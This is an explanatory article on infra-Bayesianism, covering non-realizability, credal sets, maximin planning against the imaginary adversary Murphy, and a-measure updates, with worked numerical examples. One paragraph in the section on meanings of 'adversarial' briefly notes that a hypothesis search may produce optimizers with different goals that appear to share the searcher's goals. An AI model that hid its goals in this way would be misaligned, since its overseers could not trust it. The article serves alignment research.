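# Infra-Bayesianism and reasoning against an adversary

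## What goes wrong when the truth is not among a Bayesian's hypotheses?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) have developed since 2020. It changes the Bayesian account of how agents should reason in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing the results. A Bayesian agent starts with a collection of complete descriptions of the world and shifts its confidence among them as evidence arrives. The theorems showing that this procedure works mostly assume that one of the descriptions is exactly right. Appel and Kosoy set out to remove that assumption in their founding post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Their agent's hypotheses may describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent chooses the plan with the best guaranteed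 result.

### The Bayesian setup

In *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), Brittany Gelb introduces the standard vocabulary with the example of a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. This is a smaller version with invented numbers. The bird has two steps, and each step earns a reward of 1 if it gets seeds and 0 if it doesn't. The bird knows that the left lever gives seeds half of the time. It has two hypotheses about the right lever, which gives seeds with probability 0.9 if it is "good" and 0.1 if it is "bad". In general, a hypothesis is a rule that fixes the probability of each next observation, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. The prior is the probability that the bird puts on each hypothesis at the start, say 0.4 on good and 0.6 on bad. If the bird steps on the right lever and gets seeds, Bayes' rule multiplies each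 prior probability by the probability of seeds under that hypothesis, which gives 0.36 for good and 0.06 for bad, and then rescales the two numbers to sum to one. The result is the posterior, which puts probability 0.857 on good.

A policy is a plan that fixes what the agent does after every possible history of observations. With one step to take, the bird should go left, since the right lever gives a reward with overall probability 0.42. With two steps, the best policy is to try the right lever first, then stay if it gives a reward and go left if it does not. Trying the right lever slightly lowers the expected reward on the first step, but the result helps the bird choose the second. The policy's expected reward, averaged over both hypotheses and over chance, is 1.04, compared with 1.00 for going left twice.

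Regret is the value an agent loses by not knowing from the start which hypothesis is true. If the right lever is good, a bird that knew this would step on it twice and earn 1.8 on average. The policy above earns 1.76, so its regret is 0.04. If the lever is bad, an informed bird would earn 1.0 and the policy earns 0.56, so its regret is 0.44. Bayesian regret is the average of these regrets under the prior, which here is 0.28. An agent has learned well if its regret becomes negligible relative to the length of the task as the task gets longer.

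### Realizability and the grain of truth

A problem is realizable if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and non-realizable otherwise. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the true environment any positive probability. The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory, where Kalai and Lehrer used it in 1993 to ask when players of a repeated game learn to predict each other, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues recount in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

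If an agent's prior contains a grain of truth, its forecasts merge with the true probabilities, by a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with a full proof, gives the exact condition: every event with positive true probability must have positive probability in the agent's overall forecast. A grain of truth ensures this. Then, with probability one, the largest gap between the agent's forecasts and the true probabilities, over all events in the remaining future, shrinks to zero. The reason forecasts merge is easiest to see when the true hypothesis has a definite prior weight *w*. The true probability of any history is then at most 1/*w* times the probability the agent's forecast gave it. If the weight is one in a thousand, the agent's total shortfall in logarithmic score, compared with a forecaster who knew the truth, has an expected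 value of at most about ten bits over an unlimited future, so the agent cannot keep making large errors.

Merging concerns only what happens under the policy the agent actually follows, so a bird that never tries the right lever can stay wrong about it forever. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a related gap between prediction and action. Where one wrong move can do permanent damage, a Bayes-optimal agent may avoid exploring and so never learn to act optimally, whether or not its prior contains a grain of truth.

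Without a grain of truth, merging in this strong sense is almost entirely lost, since *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition on events is essentially necessary. Weaker kinds of success are still possible. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability exactly 0.65, and an agent's prior spreads smoothly over all possible biases. The prior puts probability zero on any single bias, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply, but the agent's forecast for the next toss still converges to 0.65. Non-realizability therefore removes a guarantee, but whether it also does harm depends on how the truth relates to the hypotheses.

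### Runs that double in length

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives a case where it does. An agent watches a coin and assumes that the tosses are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and it starts by treating all biases as equally likely. After *h* heads in *N* tosses, it gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*N* + 2) on the next toss, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the agent misses the pattern, but its forecast settles at one half, which is a reasonable approximation. The coin could instead produce one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

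| Tosses so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 = 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 = 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 22/33 = 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 22/65 = 0.338 | 64 heads |

At the end of every run of heads the forecast for heads is exactly two thirds, and at the end of the runs of tails it approaches one third, so the agent favours the face that is about to stop coming up. More data do not help, because each run is one toss longer than the entire past before it. Laplace's rule weighs all past tosses equally, so roughly a third of each new run passes before the forecast crosses one half. Over many tosses, the agent puts an average probability of about 0.46 on the face that does not come up, compared with 0.5 for someone who ignores the data and always forecasts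 one half.

Meanwhile the agent grows more certain. After 2,097,151 tosses, its posterior for the bias peaks narrowly at two thirds, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, and the next 2,097,152 tosses are all tails. A gambler who knew the pattern could offer the agent an even-money bet on its favoured face just before each run begins. Because no hypothesis in its prior makes the timing of the offers relevant, the agent would accept every time, expecting to win about a third of its stake, and would lose every time.

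The sequence itself is simple. If the agent had assigned a prior probability of one in a thousand to the doubling pattern and the rest to Laplace's assumptions, its posterior on the pattern would have reached 98 percent after fifteen tosses.

Even when all of an agent's hypotheses are false, its posterior can concentrate on the ones closest to the truth. Cosma Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) gives conditions for this, measuring closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithmic score that a forecaster loses per observation by using the hypothesis in place of the truth. Roughly, a hypothesis's past performance has to indicate its future performance. Appel and Kosoy called this the best result they could find for passive Bayesian inference without realizability, but noted that it relies on the environment being ergodic,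 meaning (loosely) that its statistics settle in the long run. The doubling coin's statistics never settle, because its frequency of heads swings between one third and two thirds forever. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy rejected ergodicity as too strong an assumption for realistic cases.

### Why the truth is usually missing

Enlarging the set of hypotheses until it contains the truth solves the problem for the coin. The case for infra-Bayesianism rests on the claim that this cannot work for an agent in the real world.

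One argument is that an agent inside the world it acts on is smaller than that world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make this argument in *Embedded Agency*, contrasting such an agent with a video game player, who stands outside the game and can hold all of it in mind. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the argument in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They model the agent as an automaton running inside an environment that can carry out any computation, and prove that the agent in effect faces a partly hidden process with infinitely many states. Adding capacity does not remove the constraint, because the environment always has more. They propose an agent that never stops adapting, so being smaller than the world does not by itself lead to worst-case planning.

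Another argument, which Kosoy gives in two forms, is based on self-reference. First, no one can give an agent a reliable prediction of its own choice if the agent can read the prediction and do the opposite. Second, an agent must work with all its hypotheses to weigh them, which takes more computation than working with any single one. The agent is therefore more complex than anything in its hypothesis space, so that space cannot include an exact model of a world that contains the agent or others as complex as it is.

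The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal learner, whose prior covers an enormous class of environments, all those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI itself in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an AIXI agent that meets another AIXI agent is therefore in an environment outside its own class, so the theorems that assume realizability no longer apply to it.

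Much smaller classes have the same problem. Leike and colleagues describe a class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of which cooperates until a preset round or until the other player defects, and then always defects. The best reply to any prior over these policies is also in the class, so two Bayesian players can each have a grain of truth about the other. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply falls outside the class.

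The argument from self-reference has an exception. Leike and colleagues, and later Wyeth and colleagues in a fuller treatment, constructed a class that contains every computable strategy together with the Bayes-optimal replies to a wide range of priors over the class. The construction needs a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and that may answer at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. Leike showed in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that within the matching class of environments, a Bayesian agent keeps a grain of truth even among Bayesian agents of equal power. Agents can therefore model their equals without logical contradiction, but a program can only approximate such an oracle, and although the approximation can keep improving, the program can never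 determine how close it is. The argument from computation therefore still applies to agents with ordinary limits. For similar reasons, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that no tractable set of hypotheses can be expected to contain a complete description of the real world.

A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can identify a function without being able to compute it. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every network of points and links. The learner's two hypotheses are that the number is the size of the largest clique (a group of points that are all linked to each other) and that it is the size of the largest independent set (a group of points with no links between them). No efficient method is known for computing either number on large networks. The learner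 can still tell which hypothesis is right by asking for the number of a single network, one with *n* points that are all linked to each other. The answer is *n* if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets. The reader suggested that the difficulty of learning depends on the complexity of the whole set of hypotheses, not on the complexity of each member.

The reply under the post was that this is true but mostly immaterial, because outside contrived examples, a set of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn rarely contains members that the agent cannot feasibly evaluate. It is very hard to believe that a set people could write down in practice would be learnable and also contain an exact description of the universe. This is an unproven judgement of plausibility, but the example also proves less than it seems to. A learner that knows the function measures cliques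 still cannot work out the number for a large network. An agent needs those numbers to compare the expected rewards of its policies, and it cannot get them just by knowing which hypothesis is correct.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case, and discussions of them often refer to an "adversary". The word is used in three senses, which later sections cover.

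The first adversary is imaginary, and Appel and Kosoy call it Murphy. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent values each policy as if Murphy had picked the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. This calculation gives a guarantee, and the agent does better than the guarantee if nothing in the world is hostile.

A real opponent, such as the gambler who times bets to the doubling coin or a speaker who lies to the agent, is part of the environment and has its own aims. Planning against Murphy protects the agent from such an opponent only to the extent that the agent's hypotheses allow for what the opponent can do.

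A hypothesis can also be hostile. Demski and Garrabrant warn that searching a space rich enough to contain agents may turn up optimizers that have different goals from the searcher but an incentive to appear to share its goals. If an agent's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, some may contain such an optimizer, and the agent would then face an adversary within its own reasoning.

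## How can a set of probability distributions serve as a hypothesis?

An agent that cannot describe the whole world exactly may still know something about it. Infra-Bayesianism represents this partial knowledge as the set of all probability distributions consistent with it.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A Bayesian who treats all proportions as equally likely assigns a probability of one half to drawing a red ball. He would assign the same probability for an urn he had checked and found to contain 50 balls of each colour, although he knows far more about that urn.

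Another option is to assign no probabilities at all. Uncertainty of this kind is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about "unmeasurable uncertainty" in 1921. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) describes it as an irreducible ambiguity that cannot itself have a probability. This differs from having little confidence in a forecast, because an agent that doubts its forecast of one half but still uses it to choose among bets is behaving like any other Bayesian.

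A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that together represent one belief. For a single draw from the urn, a distribution is determined by the probability of red, so a credal set is an interval of probabilities. An observer who knows nothing about the proportion of red balls has the interval [0, 1]. If the observer then learns that at most 25 balls are red, the interval shrinks to [0, 0.25], but the observer still has no view about where in that interval the true probability is.

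### Lower expectation and maximin

The lower expectation of a reward is the smallest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives. If *C* is the credal set and *f*(*x*) is the reward when the outcome is *x*, the formula is

lower expectation of *f* = min over *P* in *C* of Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *x*. Taking the maximum instead gives the upper expectation. For example, consider a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black. When the observer knows nothing about the proportion, its lower expectation is 0 and its upper expectation is 1. After the news about the red balls, the lower expectation rises to 0.75.

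*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) treats lower expectations as prices. In one example, a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. An agent with this credal set can pay up to 0.28 for a ticket on heads and up to 0.30 for a ticket on tails without expecting a loss under any distribution in the set. These prices add up to 0.58, whereas a Bayesian's would add up to 1. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) points out that the lower expectations of all possible rewards determine the credal set uniquely.

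The maximin rule is to choose the policy whose lower expectation is highest. An observer of the urn who follows it, choosing between the ticket on black and a guaranteed 0.70, takes the 0.70 before the news and the ticket after it.

Some maximin choices are impossible for an agent with a single probability distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents a version of Ellsberg's problem with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet in the table pays 1 if it wins.

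| Bet | Wins on | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Under maximin, I is better than II and IV is better than III. Someone who maximizes expected reward under one distribution would prefer I to II only if red were more probable than blue, and IV to III only if blue were more probable than red. Many people in experiments make the maximin choices, though some later experiments suggest that this pattern is rarer than researchers usually assume.

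### Why the set can be closed and convex

A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. The urn example does not seem to need a convex set, because the urn holds whole balls. "At most 25 red" allows only 26 probabilities of red (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.25), but the credal set also includes every probability in between.

One reason to include averages of the distributions in the set is that somebody may have chosen the contents of the urn by lottery. If the observer considers two proportions possible and has no view about which is more likely, a coin toss may also have decided between them. A more practical reason is that the extra distributions never change a maximin decision. The expected reward under an average of two distributions is the average of the two expected rewards, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two.

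Axioms about rational preference also support using a set of distributions. Savage showed that an agent acts on a single probability distribution if its preferences between options are complete and meet certain rationality conditions. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) recounts a 1980 result by Girón and Ríos, who showed that similar conditions on partial preferences, where the agent may be unable to compare some options, lead to a convex set of distributions.

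A closed set contains its limits. Suppose a machine produces red balls with some probability strictly below 0.25. The expected reward of a ticket on black is then always above 0.75 but can be arbitrarily close to 0.75, so no distribution in the set is the worst. Adding the limit, 0.25, gives the set a worst case without changing the guaranteed expected reward of 0.75.

Convexity causes a problem if the set is supposed to represent beliefs accurately. For example, a coin might land heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, with independent tosses in both cases. Two heads in a row then have probability 0.81 or 0.01. In an equal mixture of the two distributions, one head has probability 0.5 and two heads have probability 0.41, so a second head follows a first with probability 0.82. A convex set that contains both distributions therefore also contains some in which the tosses are not independent,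 even though they are independent in both originals. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended convex sets, argued that an agent torn between two distributions should leave open every average of them as a possible way to settle the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* finds his argument unclear and raises the loss of independence as a further puzzle for it. This matters less for infra-Bayesianism, since the maximin choice is the same with or without the mixtures.

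Convexity also helps with computation. If the set has finitely many corners, the worst case is always at one of them, so for the urn the agent needs to check only 0 and 0.25. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) makes this part of a general theory of approximation. It orders credal sets by information, so that a smaller set ranks higher and a single distribution ranks highest, and proves that the map from a credal set to the lower and upper probabilities of an event is continuous in this ordering. Roughly, this means a program can approximate a complicated credal set by a series of shrinking sets with finitely many corners, and the probability bounds it computes will converge to the correct ones.

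### Describing one part of the world

Appel and Kosoy give the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives probability one to sequences of this kind. The odd-numbered bits can be fair coin tosses, the digits of pi in binary, the moves of an opponent, or a sequence that no program can compute.

Suppose an agent guesses 100 bits in turn and earns 1 for each correct guess. It is certain to earn 50 if it guesses 0 on every even-numbered bit. For any plan for guessing the odd-numbered bits, the set contains a distribution under which all those guesses are wrong, so the highest lower expectation is 50. Every such plan gives the same guarantee, so maximin does not favour any of them.

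Kosoy says in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that replacing the set with any average of its distributions brings back the Bayesian setting, with its reliance on realizability. An average is a single distribution, so it makes definite forecasts about the odd-numbered bits. If those are wrong, the agent may also fail to learn about the even-numbered ones.

For example, suppose a Bayesian agent has two hypotheses with equal prior weight. Under the first, the even-numbered bits are always 0 and each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin toss. The bits that actually appear are all 0. Each pair of bits has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.25 under the second, so the odds shift towards coin tosses by a factor of 2.5 per pair. After ten pairs they are about 9,500 to 1, and the agent assigns a probability of about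 one half to the next even-numbered bit being 0. It has dropped a correct description of the even-numbered bits because the same hypothesis was wrong about the odd-numbered ones.

A Bayesian could avoid this by keeping separate priors for the two halves of the sequence, but would need to know in advance where to divide it. An infra-Bayesian agent also needs a hypothesis that describes the right regularity, but that hypothesis does not have to include a forecast of everything else.

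The agent can hold several credal sets as rival hypotheses and put an ordinary prior on them. The value of a plan is the average of its lower expectations, weighted by the prior. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.6 to "the even-numbered bits are 0" and 0.4 to "the even-numbered bits are 1". If it guesses 0 on the first even-numbered bit and afterwards repeats that bit's actual value, it is guaranteed 50 correct guesses under the first hypothesis and 49 under the second, so the plan is worth 49.6. As Kosoy noted on AXRP, the agent can also merge the hypotheses into a single credal set, made up of every prior-weighted average that takes one distribution from each set.

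### Murphy

Murphy is an imaginary adversary who represents the minimum in the formula. After the agent has chosen a policy, Murphy picks the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the lower expectation, which is the minimum over the set. The world need not be hostile, and the agent can do better than this guarantee. If the urn holds 10 red balls, for example, the ticket on black has an expected reward of 0.90, above the guaranteed 0.75. If the odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses, the agent with the guarantee of 50 will average 75.

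The guarantee still depends on the set containing the truth. If the urn holds 40 red balls despite the news, the ticket is worth only 0.60. Infra-Bayesianism therefore keeps a weaker form of realizability. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) state in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that the class of hypotheses still contains a true one, but each hypothesis only partly specifies the environment. This condition is much easier to meet, since a true statement about the even-numbered bits is enough, however complicated the rest of the world is.

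The set also has to specify what Murphy can respond to. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and wins if the result matches a hidden bit that Murphy chooses. The agent wins with probability one half if Murphy has to choose the bit before the toss, but never wins if Murphy can choose it after seeing the result. The two cases have different credal sets, although the coin is fair in both and the agent is equally ignorant of the bit. The same issue comes up in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, where running two parts of a program in a different order can produce a different credal set.

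### Omega's bets

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a bet meant to show a Bayesian losing where an infra-Bayesian does not. There are two yes-no questions, A and B. The answers are independent, and each is "yes" with probability one half. An agent called Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and how its opponent will bet, chooses which question to ask. The opponent can bet on "yes", bet on "no", or decline. A correct bet earns 1.10 and a wrong one loses 1.

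Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of answering either question correctly. By that estimate, his expected reward from betting is 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so he bets. Suppose he would say "yes" to both questions, and Omega asks one he will get wrong if there is one.

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Probability | Omega asks | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/4 | either | +1.10 |
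| yes | no | 1/4 | B | −1 |
| no | yes | 1/4 | A | −1 |
| no | no | 1/4 | either | −1 |

Bob is right about both questions a quarter of the time, so his expected reward is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475. Any other pair of answers has the same expected reward, because Omega adjusts its choice of question to Bob's answers.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every joint distribution over the two answers and the question asked in which the answers are independent and each has even odds. The choice of question can depend on the answers in any way. If she plans to bet on both questions, her lower expectation is −0.475. If she plans to bet only on A, it is −0.5, because Omega might ask A whenever her answer is wrong and B otherwise. Declining both gives 0 under every distribution in the set, so by the maximin rule she declines both.

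Gelb calls this a Dutch book and describes Bob's loss as guaranteed, which overstates the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. Bob wins one round in four, so he loses money on average but not on every bet. If the game repeats with new questions, a net loss becomes almost certain, since his chance of being ahead is about 8 percent after ten rounds and less than one in 100,000 after a hundred. A true Dutch book also works whatever the facts turn out to be, so the person offering it does not need to know them, whereas Omega needs to know the answers. Bob's mistake is to accept bets from someone better informed than he is, which is unwise but not incoherent.

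A Bayesian can avoid this mistake. Suppose Bob assigns probability *q* to Omega choosing questions against him, and otherwise expects an arbitrary choice. Betting is then worth 0.05 − 0.525*q*, so he declines when *q* is above about 0.095. Al-Najjar and Weinstein made a similar point about Ellsberg's urn in 2009. In real life, someone who offers a bet probably has an advantage, and a Bayesian model that includes this suspicion can produce Ellsberg's pattern of choices without credal sets.

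For this solution to work, Bob has to believe that Omega's choice of question depends on his own plan. Otherwise some bet will always look good to him, because whatever probability he gives to "yes" on the question he hears, either "yes" or "no" has at least an even chance, and so an expected reward of at least 0.05. Gelb regards this dependence as an odd causal structure. It is not especially odd if Omega has studied Bob, but Bob then needs a model of someone who models him, which leads back to the problem of self-reference. He also needs a probability for hostile selection, perhaps with no evidence about it. Ingrid needs neither the model nor the probability, because Murphy responds to her plan automatically. However, she also declines when Omega is choosing at random, and gives up 0.05 each time. Whether such caution is excessive in general is covered in the later discussion of worst-case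 planning.

The result also depends on which credal set Ingrid has. If hers contained only distributions in which the choice of question is independent of the answers, every bet would have a lower expectation of 0.05, and she would accept and lose as Bob does. A private coin would also change the result. If Omega must choose the question before a fair toss decides between "yes" and "no", the bet wins half the time whichever question Omega asks, and its expected reward is 0.05 even against a hostile Omega. Both Bob and Ingrid could use this method if they trusted the coin. Appel and Kosoy deliberately do not build that trust into their theory. In the theory, policies are deterministic, and any random number generator is part of the environment, where it may be biased or Omega may be able to read it.

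### From sets of environments to causal laws

When an agent guesses bits or accepts bets, its choice affects only its reward. Usually, an agent's actions also affect what it observes. For such an agent, infra-Bayesianism uses a causal law as the hypothesis, which assigns to each policy a credal set over histories. It uses this instead of the more obvious choice, a set of environments, each of which fixes how the world responds to every action.

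A bird can step once on one of two levers. It knows that the left lever gives seeds with probability 0.5 and the right lever gives them with some probability between 0.3 and 0.9. The causal law assigns the probability 0.5 to the policy "left" and the interval from 0.3 to 0.9 to the policy "right". The lower expectations are 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right, so a bird that follows maximin goes left. A Bayesian bird that spread its belief evenly over the interval would expect 0.6 from the right lever and go right. Kosoy and Pathak write the same rule for any one-step choice *x* with outcome *y* and reward *r*(*x*, *y*). If *h*(*x*) is the credal set that the hypothesis *h* assigns to *x*, then the value of *x* is the minimum expected reward over the distributions in *h*(*x*), and the value of *h* is the maximum of these values over all choices.

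Appel and Kosoy moved from environments to causal laws because different sets of environments can be equivalent for every decision. Suppose the bird knows only that one of two environments is real. In one version, either both levers give seeds or neither does. In another, exactly one lever gives seeds, but the bird does not know which. If the bird acts only once, these are the same problem, because in both versions each lever gives seeds in one environment and nothing in the other. Each policy therefore has the same credal set in both versions, and a lower expectation of 0. Adding a third environment to the first version, in which only the left lever works, would not change this. A causal law removes these redundant differences because it records only what each policy can lead to.

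The causal law keeps the differences that affect what the bird can guarantee. If the bird has two steps and the levers do not change between them, it can try the left lever and switch if no seeds come. This policy is certain to earn at least 1 if exactly one lever works, but may earn nothing in the version where both levers may be empty. The two versions now have different causal laws and different best guarantees.

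Under certain conditions, one can work backwards from a causal law to a set of environments. A rule that assigns credal sets directly to policies can also describe a world that reacts to the agent's whole plan, as Omega does. This matters when the environment contains predictors.

### Earlier work

Most of these ideas are older than infra-Bayesianism. From the 1970s onwards, Levi argued that a rational agent's belief can be a convex set of distributions. An agent could examine its evidence carefully and conclude that any single number would be arbitrary, so holding a set did not mean it was unsure what it believed. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed this approach into a full theory of statistics and popularized the term "imprecise probability". His central concept, the coherent lower prevision, is a lower expectation that the agent can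 treat as a consistent set of buying prices.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known axioms for maximin in 1989. Under their most distinctive axiom, which concerns hedging, an agent that is indifferent between two options does not rank a mixture of them below either one. In Ellsberg's original urn, a ticket on red and a ticket on black each have a lower expectation of 0, but half a share in each pays 0.5 whichever color is drawn. Another axiom requires that mixing the same certain reward into both options does not change which one the agent prefers. Together with more standard conditions, these axioms imply that the agent acts as if it maximized the lower expectation over a closed, convex set of distributions. The theorem supports maximin only for an agent that accepts the hedging axiom, and it does not determine which set the agent should have.

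Operations researchers extended worst-case planning to sequences of decisions. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only a set that contains these probabilities, and looks for the policy with the best worst case. If the adversary can choose the probabilities separately at every state, the planner can find this policy by working backwards from the end, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. In the standard version the planner is given the set, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent may begin with many candidate sets and has to learn from experience which one describes its environment.

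Kosoy said on AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she had the idea for infra-Bayesianism, and that its main novelty was the connection to reinforcement learning. Aryal and colleagues stress that infra-Bayesianism does more than apply credal sets directly, because its a-measures add to each distribution a constant that records value from branches already ruled out.

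## How should the agent update when evidence arrives?

An infra-Bayesian agent could choose its whole policy before the first observation and follow it without updating. But a policy covers every possible history, so working it all out in advance is rarely feasible. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) explains that a good update rule lets the agent make each decision when it comes up and still follow the policy it would have chosen at the start.

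### Updating each distribution separately

The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the credal set and keep the results as the new set. This is called setwise conditioning, and it is the usual rule in work on imprecise probability.

An invented example shows what the method loses. An engineer has two models of a machine with a warning light and assigns no probabilities to them. The light comes on with probability 0.5 under model P and 0.01 under model Q. If it comes on, a Bayesian would multiply the odds in favour of P by 50, whatever they were before. Setwise conditioning works out what P and Q each predict given the light and puts both results in the new set, which keeps no record of how unlikely the light was under Q. Q would leave the set only if it had given the light a probability of zero. (The method can also widen a range of probabilities whatever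 the agent observes, an effect called dilation that matters for testimony.)

Besides losing this information, setwise conditioning can make an agent abandon its own best plan. An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it still prefers what its best initial plan told it to do. A Bayesian agent is dynamically consistent, but an agent that combines maximin with setwise conditioning may not be.

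### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

In their introduction, Appel and Kosoy demonstrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the face that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the two environments.

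| If heads, say | If tails, say | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| heads | tails | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| tails | tails | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The maximin policy is to say "tails" every time. If the coin lands heads, setwise conditioning keeps both environments, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Saying "heads" would then earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it says "heads", it is following a policy that guaranteed only 0.25 at the start, while always saying "tails" guaranteed 0.50.

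With a small change to the rewards, the agent is no longer indifferent between keeping its plan and abandoning it. Suppose REVERSE HEADS gives a reward of 0.1 for saying "heads" when the coin lands heads. Saying "tails" every time still has the highest lower expectation at the start, 0.50 compared with 0.30 for the next best policies. But once the coin has landed heads, setwise conditioning gives "heads" a lower expectation of 0.1 and "tails" a lower expectation of 0, so the agent abandons its plan and says "heads".

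The reversal happens because Murphy gets a second choice. At the start, Murphy must pick one environment for the whole policy. COPY is worse for an agent that always says "tails", but it also gives that agent the full reward of 1 when the coin lands tails. After setwise conditioning, the reward on the tails branch no longer counts, so Murphy can pick COPY without giving anything up. Kosoy described this on AXRP as a failure of hedging. The best initial plan may accept a risk on one branch because another branch makes up for it, and an agent that forgets the other branch no longer has a reason to accept the risk. This cannot happen with a single probability distribution, because the expected reward is then a sum over branches and the agent can maximize each part separately.

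### A-measures

To repair the rule, Appel and Kosoy attach more information to each distribution. An a-measure is a pair (*m*, *b*). The first part, *m*, is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor, which can be any number from zero upwards. The second part, *b*, is a constant that records value from branches already ruled out, and it is also at least zero. The value that an a-measure gives to a reward function *f* is

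*m*(*f*) + *b*,

where *m*(*f*) is the expected reward under the distribution, multiplied by the scale factor. At the start, every distribution in a credal set has a scale factor of 1 and a constant of 0.

Suppose the agent then observes that an event *L* has happened. Let *g* be the reward that its plan would have earned on the branches outside *L*. The raw update replaces each a-measure as follows:

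(*m*, *b*) → (*m* restricted to *L*, *b* + the expected value of *g* outside *L* under *m*).

Restricting *m* to *L* removes the weight on all outcomes outside *L* without rescaling the remaining weight to total one. In the engineer's case, the scale factor drops to 0.5 for P and 0.01 for Q, so the set still records how well each model predicted the light.

Without the constants, the agent would give the most weight to the model that predicted the observation worst. A model that gave the observation a low probability has a small scale factor after the update, so it yields small values and easily becomes the worst case. The constants correct this by adding back the expected reward from the excluded branches, which the restriction removed.

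In the coin example, suppose the agent planned to say "tails" if the coin landed tails. Under this plan, the tails branch contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. These amounts become the constants when the coin lands heads.

| Environment | Scale factor | Constant | Value of "heads" | Value of "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
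| Minimum | | | 0.25 | 0.50 |

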